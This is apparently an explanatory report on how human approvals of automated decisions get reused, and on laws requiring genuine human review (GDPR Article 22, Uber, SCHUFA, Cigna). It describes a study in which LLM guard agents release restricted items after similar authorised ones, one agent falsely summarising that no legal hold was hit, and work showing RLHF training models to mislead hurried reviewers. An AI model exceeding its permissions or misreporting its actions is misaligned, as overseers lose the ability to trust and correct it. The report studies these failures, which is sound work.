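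Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the 2025 complaint but gave no date for a decision. It is unclear whether the regulator had reached one by December 2026. An earlier complaint from Privacy International, about the GPS tagging of migrants, led the ICO to issue an enforcement notice against the Home Office. An investigation of IPIC could also produce the missing figures if the ICO asks for the acceptance rate and has an independent reviewer examine a sample of the accepted cases.

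## How a human decision is reused by the system

A Home Office official who accepts an IPIC recommendation decides one person's case. Other systems reuse a human decision in later cases, including ones nobody looks at, so one careless decision can do much more damage.

Take the office that must delete customers' files on request but keep any file that a pending court case may need. Its software asks a manager about Ben, whose file matters to a lawsuit, and the manager answers "keep". The software can use this resolution in four ways:

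| Use | What the system stores | Later cases it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Apply it once | At most a log entry | None |
| Write a rule or exception | "Keep files linked to a pending case" | All cases that meet the condition |
| Store it as a precedent | Ben's case and the answer | Cases that the system treats as similar |
| Use it as training data | Small changes throughout a model | Possibly any case |

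A developer who gives standing permission for a shell command creates a new rule, and so does OpenAI when it revises its Model Spec. A hospital that trains software to predict which alerts doctors will override uses the doctors' decisions as training data.

If the software applies the answer once, a mistake can't spread, but the manager has to answer again for every other customer in the lawsuit. A written rule saves that work, and people can read it before it takes effect. A precedent is harder to check because it applies to whatever cases the system treats as similar. Training a model on the answer is the hardest to undo, since deleting the original record doesn't remove its effect on the model.

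### Corrections that become exceptions

Ripple-down rules are an older way to turn corrections into rules. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed the method in the late 1980s, after maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests. They had noticed that experts are good at explaining why one case differs from another, but these explanations often fail as general rules.

The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When the program gets a new case wrong, an expert gives the right answer and picks a feature that the new case has and the stored case lacks. The program then adds an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and checks the exception only when that rule applies.

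Suppose the office's program starts with one rule, "delete the file if the customer asks", and one stored case, that of Ana, a private customer with no lawsuit.

1. Ben, a business customer, asks for deletion. The program answers "delete", and the manager corrects this to "keep". Ben differs from Ana in being a business customer and in having a file linked to a pending case. The manager picks the pending case.
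2. Cleo, a private customer, also has a file linked to a pending case, but the court has released it. The program answers "keep", and the manager corrects this to "delete". Cleo differs from Ben in being a private customer and in having a released file. The manager picks the release.

The program now has three nested rules:

- Delete the file if the customer asks (Ana).
  - Except: keep it if it is linked to a pending case (Ben).
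    - Except: delete it if the court has released it (Cleo).

Nobody had to rewrite the earlier rules, and Ana and Ben still get the right answers. Pathologists at a Sydney hospital used the method in the 1990s to maintain a system that commented on laboratory results, and they could add rules without a programmer.

The method doesn't protect against a hasty correction. If the manager had picked "private customer" for Cleo, the program would have accepted that too, because Ben is a business customer. It would then have deleted the file of any private customer in a pending lawsuit who asked it to. The comparison with Ben guarantees only that the program still decides Ben's case correctly. But an auditor could at least read the bad rule and trace it to Cleo's case.

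### The cartoon in Meta's image bank

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stores some of its reviewers' decisions about images as precedents. When reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, Meta can convert the image into a short string of data called a hash and put the hash in a "bank". Software can then compare images in new uploads and existing posts with the bank. The software deletes a match, puts a warning over it or leaves it alone, depending on how Meta has set up that bank.

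The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case caused by one wrong entry. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations don't.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in the form of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground with batons. In January 2022, Meta's software removed the post because it matched an entry in an image bank covering criminal organisations. Only three people had viewed the post, and nobody had reported it.

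The reviewers had to decide whether a rule covered the image, which is closer to a question of fact than to a rule conflict. The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules. Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added it to a bank by mistake, but also that two reviewers must agree before an image is added under this policy. The Board's decision doesn't make clear whether two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

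The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence, and later admitted that this was wrong as well. 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 210 of them won. Each successful appeal corrected only one removal, and the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing any copy of it.

The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the user's post disappeared. A month later, when the Board asked about the case, the cartoon was still in the bank. The company then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so it is unclear what share of the affected users appealed.

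The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should re-examine a banked image when many users appeal and many of them win.
- It should limit the time between flagging a banked image and removing it from the bank.
- It should publish how often it banks images by mistake, broken down by policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta accepted the first two recommendations in part, saying that its banks differ too much for a single standard. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of the appeals succeed. It declined to publish the error rates the Board had asked for, arguing that figures for one part of its system could confuse people.

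In November 2023 Meta called the first recommendation complete, after setting up a working group to standardise how teams run the banks. The Board had asked for the appeal rates that trigger a review and for public confirmation that reviews cover every bank that targets violating content, but Meta's update provides neither.

A more substantial change came in the second half of 2024. Meta reported that its software now detects when a banked image is matching many harmless posts, and stops acting on that image until somebody reviews it, which staff should do within 36 hours. An unanswered alert therefore leaves posts up, whereas in the cartoon case the software kept removing them. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta listed the recommendation on time limits as complete, though still only implemented "in part".

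A safeguard that relies on appeals can't work until enough people have appealed. If 5 percent of affected users appeal and 98 percent of those appeals succeed, a circuit breaker set at 10 successful appeals trips after about 200 removals. An image that only 50 people have posted would probably never trip it.

The same mechanism can also spread a good decision. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image on Instagram that a user reported as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Once the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a bank so its software could find other copies.

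### Correct decisions as misleading precedents

Meta's reviewers chose to store the cartoon, but a language model can treat an earlier decision as a precedent without anyone asking it to, because the decision is still in its conversation history. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

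Each model acted as a guard on a user's device. A larger model in the cloud asked it to delete files, approve refunds or remove software packages, one item at a time. The guard could carry out the request (which the researchers call releasing the item), skip it or ask the user. Some items were restricted: files under a legal hold, refunds above the agent's limit that no manager had approved, and packages that other code still used. The instructions didn't state these restrictions, so the guard had to infer them from each item's record.

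The experiment compared pairs of queues. Each queue had ten items, and the seventh was always restricted. The two queues in a pair differed only in the third item. In one queue it was an ordinary item, and in the other it was a "look-alike", which had the same kind of restriction as the seventh item except that somebody with authority had lifted it. Releasing the look-alike was therefore correct. The effect of this precedent is

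$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{item 7 released} \mid \text{item 3 a look-alike}) - \Pr(\text{item 7 released} \mid \text{item 3 ordinary})$$

A guard that judged every item by its own record would have $\Delta = 0$. The estimate includes runs in which the guard didn't release the look-alike, so it slightly understates the effect of an actual release.

The worst model was Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, released in August 2026. It wrongly released the seventh item in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary item, and in 813 of 1,536 after a look-alike. Its safe rate, the share of runs without a violation, fell from 94.5 to 47.1 percent. The table shows 7 of the 13 models:

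| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The safe rate fell in all 13 models, but the evidence is weak for the least affected ones. Seed-OSS-36B's drop comes from 4 violations in 1,536 runs. Tian and colleagues also report each model's result at the sampling setting where the effect was largest. At the setting all the models shared, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations with either kind of queue.

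This fault is easy to miss. Qwen3.5-9B made 45 mistakes when a look-alike was included but only one in 192 runs with ordinary items, so a tester who used only ordinary items would have thought it almost perfectly safe.

Repeating a refused request makes a wrong release more likely. When Nemotron-3.5 received the same request in ten separate sessions, the chance of at least one wrong release was about 18 percent without a look-alike and 75 percent with one. If every restricted item had the same 53 percent chance of release each time, at least one of ten attempts would almost always succeed. The measured 75 percent is lower because the model releases some items nearly every time and others rarely.

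### Editing the history to find the cause

Tian and colleagues suspected that the guard was copying its own earlier action without checking the new item's status. To test this, they edited the conversation history and reran the model at the restricted item.

In runs where the guard had released the look-alike, the researchers changed only that action, from "release" to "skip". This made the guard more likely to skip the restricted item too. Changing the action to "ask" likewise made the guard more likely to ask. Because models often repeat themselves, the researchers also tried the skip edit on an ordinary item, which changed the later skip rate only about a fifth as much. The guard was therefore mostly copying what it had done with a similar item.

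Other edits support this explanation. A single look-alike was enough to cause the effect, even with several ordinary items after it, and adding three more look-alikes strengthened it only slightly. In the refund task, violations became more common as the approved refund got closer in amount to the restricted one. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87 percent of the effect in every model tested.

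The guards apparently broke the rule unknowingly. Most of the models that were asked for a one-word verdict before each action wrote "ALLOWED" before the wrong release. Measurements inside two Qwen models showed that they still represented the restriction marking, so they seem to have wrongly treated it as no longer applying.

The precedents in this experiment were the model's own correct decisions, but some of them depended on a person's authorisation. In the file task, the legal department had lifted the hold on the look-alike file. In the refund task, a named manager had approved the payment. The guard in effect extended a person's permission for one item to another that the person had never considered. One guard deleted a file that was still on hold and wrote in its summary, "No legal hold conflicts encountered". An auditor who trusted that summary would think the lawyers had released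 both files.

This was a question of fact, since the record showed whether the restriction still applied. The ripple-down program would handle it correctly, because its exception for Cleo applies only if the court has released the file in question. Tian and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Liang and colleagues, who found that an agent's notes from harmless sessions can turn a one-time permission into a standing rule, which carries the mistake into later sessions.

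### Training the guard to check each item

The researchers' remedy, Paired Decision Distillation, trains an affected model on the decisions of a less affected one, in this case Qwen3.8-27B. Every training queue contained a restricted item and a look-alike, in either order, and a matching queue showed the restricted item with its restriction lifted. The model therefore had to learn to check whether a restriction still applied, rather than refuse every item marked as restricted.

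They trained eleven models this way. On new queues of the same kinds, the safe rate after a look-alike rose to between 99.9 and 100 percent, and the models still released the look-alikes at least as often as before. On two unfamiliar tasks, approving timesheets and dispatching maintenance work, the training removed the effect in most models but failed in Nemotron-Cascade-2 and Jais-3-7B.

Simpler remedies had drawbacks. Telling the guard to check each item's status worked in one experiment but not in another. Having the same model judge each release again without the earlier history removed the effect in six of seven models, but it needed an extra model call for every release and made the guard ask the user more often.

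These were small models, with at most about 36 billion parameters, working through artificial queues. In the main tests, they had to answer without reasoning first. The effect also appeared in a separate customer-service test with reasoning switched on, where an added rule forbade the agent to reactivate a suspended phone line after the contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 18 of 384 runs after an ordinary change to an account, and in 237 of 384 after correctly reactivating a similar line. The other three models in that test also broke the rule more often after the similar case, but by much less. How much the largest commercial models are affected is still unknown.

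### When careless approvals become training data

A precedent in a conversation disappears when the session ends, unless somebody saves it. Training makes a decision's influence last longer. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by signals such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training a system on human approvals could create a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. The developer counts the plan as a success and trains the system to produce more like it. The system learns to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes problems harder for the next reviewer to notice. Careless approvals then become more common, and the next round of training is worse.

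This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct actions that somebody has properly checked. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential and report no experiment that tests it, so each step needs its own evidence.

The argument's first premise is that machine output changes what people decide. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, in which 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels for texts on subjective tasks with several plausible answers. Some people saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked unaided. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted the suggested labels, which significantly changed the overall mix of answers.

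The experiment also showed that such labels can distort a test. The language models scored significantly higher when the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key. Suppose unaided people agree with a model on 60 of 100 texts. If people who see its suggestions adopt them for half of the other 40, the model's score rises from 60 to 80 percent even though the model hasn't changed.

The changed labels weren't necessarily worse, since these tasks had no agreed answers. Unresolvable conflicts have none either, so a reviewer who follows the machine's suggestion may be making a reasonable choice. But the labels no longer provide an independent check on the machine.

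Permission prompts provide clearer examples of bad labels. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. A developer who treated every approval as an example of good behaviour would have mislabelled all 910. In everyday use most commands are harmless, so most approvals would be correct labels, but the errors would be concentrated among the rare dangerous commands, where correct labels matter most.

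Tian and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for the next step, that training on bad labels produces a worse system. They trained three student models on the actions of Nemotron-3.5, the most affected guard. The students' safe rates after a look-alike fell from between 73 and 82 percent before training to between 36.5 and 38.5 percent afterward. The students also made mistakes without a look-alike. The teacher was a model, but careless human decisions could plausibly do similar harm.

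The loop also occurs only if training makes mistakes harder for people to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this most directly. The researchers trained models with rewards meant to reflect human preferences, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

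These experiments support the main steps separately, but none followed a system through repeated rounds of approval and retraining. The loop could be weak in practice if developers also train on evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, such as whether code passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on preferences can play a part in oversight if developers check the approvals against independent measures of how well people reviewed.

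They also point out that developers are moving towards feedback from AI systems. That weakens the loop they describe, because a tired reviewer's approval has less influence on training, but it also reduces the influence of a careful reviewer's refusal.

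## Laws that require a real human decision

A careless approval can also deprive somebody of a legal right. Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and the restriction usually stops applying once a person takes part. Courts and regulators must therefore decide how much a person has to do to count as taking part. These laws mostly concern people who confirm what software proposes about somebody's job, loan or medical bill, and are not about rule conflicts as such.

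### Article 22 and the token signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation needs safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these may include a right to have a human step in.

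Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a lender's software rejects 10,000 loan applications in a month, and an employee clicks "confirm" on every one. The applicants get the same results they would have got without the employee. If those clicks took the decisions outside Article 22, any lender could avoid the law by hiring someone to click "confirm".

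European data-protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they finalised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under these guidelines, human involvement must be more than symbolic and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, requires only that a human be present in the decision chain, so a perfunctory click could satisfy it. That is a fair reading of the text alone, but the guidelines require more, as did a Dutch court when it examined how Uber removes drivers.

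### The Uber drivers

Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required these employees to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. They had to decide whether the driver had committed fraud, which is a question of fact.

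Both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. That could be a safeguard if they worked independently. Suppose each employee notices 40 percent of false accusations. An innocent driver then loses the account only if both employees miss the mistake, which happens $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$ percent of the time. If the second employee copies the first, it happens 60 percent of the time.

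The main issue in the case was whether these decisions were "solely" automated (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam District Court sided with Uber in March 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers.

The appeal court had no recording of anyone reviewing a case, so it relied on what Uber could show:

- Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the three decisions.
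- Nothing indicated that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.
- Uber offered no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block, and whose fate then depended on the conversation.

The last point comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which also places the risk team in Kraków. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

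The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The court held that Uber had failed to show that its Kraków staff did more than rubber-stamp the software's decisions. It did not find that they had rubber-stamped any, which would have been much harder to establish. An interview is also imperfect evidence of judgement, because an employee can listen and then follow the software anyway, while a careful analyst might correctly clear a driver from trip records alone. But an interview can give the reviewer facts that the software doesn't have, and it is hard to claim that one took place if the driver says it didn't.

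The human role also determined whether the drivers got an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the court held that this right covers only decisions that count as solely automated. For those, a company must disclose the factors it considered and how it weighted them, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found a complete refusal disproportionate. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, which cost it €584,000 in penalties.

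Metikoš criticises the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian regulator had granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company can avoid both the ban and the duty to explain by adding a person to the process, which gives it two reasons to make a token review look genuine.

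### The fine that followed

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, also under Article 22. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations involved a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine was not a penalty for token review.

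Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, so a court may have to examine what its staff did in those cases.

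A newer collective action could apply Article 22 much more widely. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak.nl), the claimants allege that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Uber can have a person review a deactivation, but reviewing every fare that way would keep passengers waiting too long. If the claim succeeds, Uber would probably have to rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22 or change how the software works.

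### A credit score that others follow

The Amsterdam court looked for a human within one company. In the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023, one company ran the software and another employed the human.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman the court papers call OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only a general outline and said the details were a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank decides who gets a loan.

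The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

The Court's main concern was a gap in protection that would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it because it hadn't refused the loan.

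This makes a token signature much less useful, because involving a person at the bank doesn't necessarily make the score less automated. It also leaves the agency in an odd position, since its legal duties depend on how its customers behave.

Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score is hard. If a lender refuses 98 percent of applicants with poor scores, its staff may be following the scores, or they may be finding missed payments in the same applicants' files. The informative cases are those where the score conflicts with the rest of the file. Suppose 200 applicants have poor scores but otherwise spotless files. If staff refuse 190 of them, the score is almost certainly deciding the outcome, but if they refuse 20, it isn't.

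The Polish job centres might have struggled to pass this test, because counsellors there rarely changed the computer's profiles. However, automated decisions can fall within an exception to Article 22 if a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. The new definition itself rules out token review, because a decision counts as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A reviewer who relies heavily on a score is therefore less likely to count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations that say what is or isn't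 meaningful.

The Act also loosens the rules by letting organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

An organisation that uses a token reviewer to pretend a person decided can therefore get round a ban in the EU, while in Britain it would more often get round the safeguards, including the right to ask for a real person. The dispute over the Home Office's IPIC tool is partly about whether officials' reviews are meaningful in this sense.

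The Information Commissioner's Office gives more practical advice in its guidance on AI, which it put under review when the Act passed. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it along with all the available input data and any other relevant factors. The Office also warns that if people routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

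The second condition matters because frequent agreement proves very little by itself. But it is reasonable to ask an organisation with a very high agreement rate for other evidence that its staff are reading the cases.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while the systems are in use, whether or not a person approves each result. The high-risk category includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and migration.

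The Act splits the work between two parties. The provider, which develops the system, has to design it so that an overseer can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes from Article 26.

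The division is reasonable in principle, but each party controls only some of the causes of bad review. In Poland, the labour ministry designed the software, while the local offices had the heavy caseloads. A provider can warn an overseer about automation bias but can't give that person more time for each case.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Requiring separate checks addresses the weakness in a two-person check like Uber's, where the second reviewer may copy the first.

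Baum and Laux think Article 14 could protect people better than the wording of Article 22 seems to. Under their definition, someone who must click "approve" on every decision is part of the process, but is an overseer only if they are prepared and able to intervene. A person who watches many automatic decisions and can stop the bad ones might do more good than one who clicks through all of them. That seems plausible when mistakes form a visible pattern, but less so when each mistake depends on a fact about one individual.

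*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, after SCHUFA, a company could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, a bank could train its staff well and give them a working override button, and they might still follow the credit score nearly every time. The paper also suggests that the provider and the deployer may share responsibility under the GDPR, because each has duties to counter automation bias.

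These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses listed above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 is not yet binding in December 2026, and courts have had no chance to rule on what counts as effective oversight.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

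American health insurers have faced a similar question under insurance law. The best-known case involves Cigna, which used a system called PXDX to check whether each test or procedure claimed was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system put the claim in a batch for denial, and one of Cigna's doctors signed off on the batch.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, March 2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal company documents. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

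The average is the doctors' total time divided by the number of claims, so a doctor didn't necessarily look at each claim for 1.2 seconds. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time, and a batch of 50 takes one minute. A doctor could have spent that minute on one odd-looking claim and none on the other 49. However the doctors divided their time, they can't have read the medical records of more than a tiny fraction of these patients.

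Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and only checked whether the codes on common, low-cost tests matched the company's published policies. It also said the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. This last point is true in a narrow sense, but some patients were left with the bill.

The rest of Cigna's defence undermines its case. If the doctor only had to confirm that two codes didn't match, the signature added nothing, because the software had already done that. Deciding whether the test was medically necessary for that patient would have taken far longer than 1.2 seconds. ProPublica describes one patient whose claim for a vitamin D test was refused, and who won after an outside reviewer examined it. A patient like this may have good reasons for a test that isn't on the list, and a doctor can discover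 them only by opening the file.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let others continue, including one that Cigna had breached its duties to the members of its health plans. The plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and the judge found that Cigna could not reasonably read those words to cover a denial that an algorithm had in effect made. The ruling decided only whether the claims could continue, so it didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had actually done.

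State legislatures have written stricter rules. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the relevant field, to decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that its tool is too simple to be AI. Arizona's law, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source.

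Neither law sets a minimum review time. That may be sensible, because a doctor can handle some claims properly in seconds and an insurer could meet any minimum by leaving files open on a screen. But it means a patient who suspects a batch signature still needs the insurer's internal records to prove it, and in Cigna's case journalists made those records public.

### Whether the requirement does harm

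The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that many of these laws make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that called for some form of human oversight. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
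3. Governments nevertheless point to the human reviewer when they adopt a faulty or controversial tool, which makes the tool look safer than it is.
4. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame, and the people who chose and built the tool escape it.

Decent evidence supports the second step. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Baum and Laux cite, found that showing people an algorithm's risk scores can change their decisions, sometimes making those decisions less accurate or less fair. The permission-prompt experiment, in which testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, is further evidence.

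The fourth step resembles what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The headline blaming human error for the Waymo school bus incident in Austin may be an example, since Waymo chose the question, the screen and how much weight the car gave the worker's answer.

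Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

One reply is that human reviewers do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as treating people with dignity, justifying a decision, slowing a process down and giving people someone to hold accountable. An Uber driver may reasonably want to explain an odd trip to a person even if that person isn't especially good at detecting fraud. But Crootof and colleagues also criticise laws that add a human without saying which role the human should fill, so they agree with much of Green's argument.

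Baum and Laux instead reply that if a front-line reviewer is too involved in the process to be critical, the organisation can add people at other levels to look at overall patterns or check legal compliance. Someone who saw that Cigna's doctors were denying claims in 1.2 seconds each could have raised the alarm without re-examining any claims. This answers the second step only if those people have some independence, because a manager pleased with the savings might see the same figure and do nothing.

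The Uber ruling is also a partial answer to the third step. Uber pointed to its human reviewers, but their nominal review ultimately didn't protect the company. However, the drivers needed two court cases to get that result, and most people who lose an account never sue. Green's criticism applies best to laws that require only a reviewer's presence. When a law makes the organisation prove the review was real, the disagreement is mainly about whether enough reviewers can do the job well, which depends on evidence about particular safeguards.

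### What a court can observe

No court can see whether a reviewer was thinking. It has to infer this from things that leave a trace, and the laws differ in which of those they cover:

| Evidence | EU, Article 22 | UK | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power and competence to change the decision | The same, in the regulator's guidance | Power to disregard or reverse the output | A licensed professional must decide |
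| Information | All relevant data | All input data and other relevant factors | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | The patient's own history and circumstances |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Reasons | Uber had to show how staff influenced the result | Information about the decision, if no human was meaningfully involved | A right to have the system's role explained, for many high-risk uses | Written reasons for a denial |
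| Record of changes | Uber's lack of examples counted against it | Routine agreement without real assessment is a warning sign | Automatic logs | Regulators can inspect the tool |

Authority is the easiest of these to prove and probably the least informative, because reviewers need it to decide but may never use it. The Polish counsellors had the power to change any profile, and Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign.

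Access to information is better evidence of a real decision if the system logs what the reviewer opened. A doctor who never opened a patient's file can't have considered what was in it. But a log showing that the file was opened doesn't prove that anyone read it, and neither does a ticked box for "considered all relevant factors".

Similarly, a very short review time can rule out a proper review, which is why the figure of 1.2 seconds damaged Cigna so much, but a long time does little to prove that one took place. Courts also need the time spent on individual cases, because an average doesn't show whether a doctor studied one claim and signed the rest unread.

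Written reasons are stronger evidence that a person decided when they mention something specific that the software didn't supply, such as what a driver said in an interview. They are also getting easier to fake, because a language model can write a plausible, individual explanation for each of 300,000 denials. A court would therefore want to know who wrote the reasons and whether they existed before the decision.

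A record of the decisions that reviewers changed is harder to fake, because the organisation has to let some people keep their accounts or get their money. Uber could have helped its case considerably by listing drivers whom the software had flagged and the Kraków team had cleared. A court would still need to look at some of the cases, because a team that cleared drivers at random could produce the same list.

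## Proposals for better review and how they have tested

Courts examine a review after someone complains. Designers and employers can act earlier, by asking people fewer questions or by changing how people answer them. Researchers have tested some of these changes with people, but others only in simulations.

### Asking only when it helps

A system that escalates fewer cases leaves its reviewers more time for each one, but it also decides more cases without review. Learning to defer is a method for choosing which cases to escalate. The system estimates how likely it and the reviewer each are to be wrong about a case, then escalates the case only if doing so lowers the expected loss.

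Let $q_s$ be the chance that the system is wrong, $q_h$ the chance that the person is wrong, $c$ the cost of a mistake and $a$ the cost of asking. The system should ask when

$$c\,q_h + a < c\,q_s$$

Suppose the office's software has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a deletion, the manager has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and asking takes \$2 of the manager's time. If a mistake costs \$500, asking prevents \$35 of expected damage, so the software should ask. If the file is a scratch copy that costs \$5 to replace, asking prevents only 35 cents of expected damage, so the software should decide alone.

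Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the rule for the simplest case, in which all mistakes cost the same and asking is free. For a case $x$ with possible answers $y$, the system defers if

$$\Pr(\text{person is right} \mid x) \ge \max_y \Pr(y \mid x)$$

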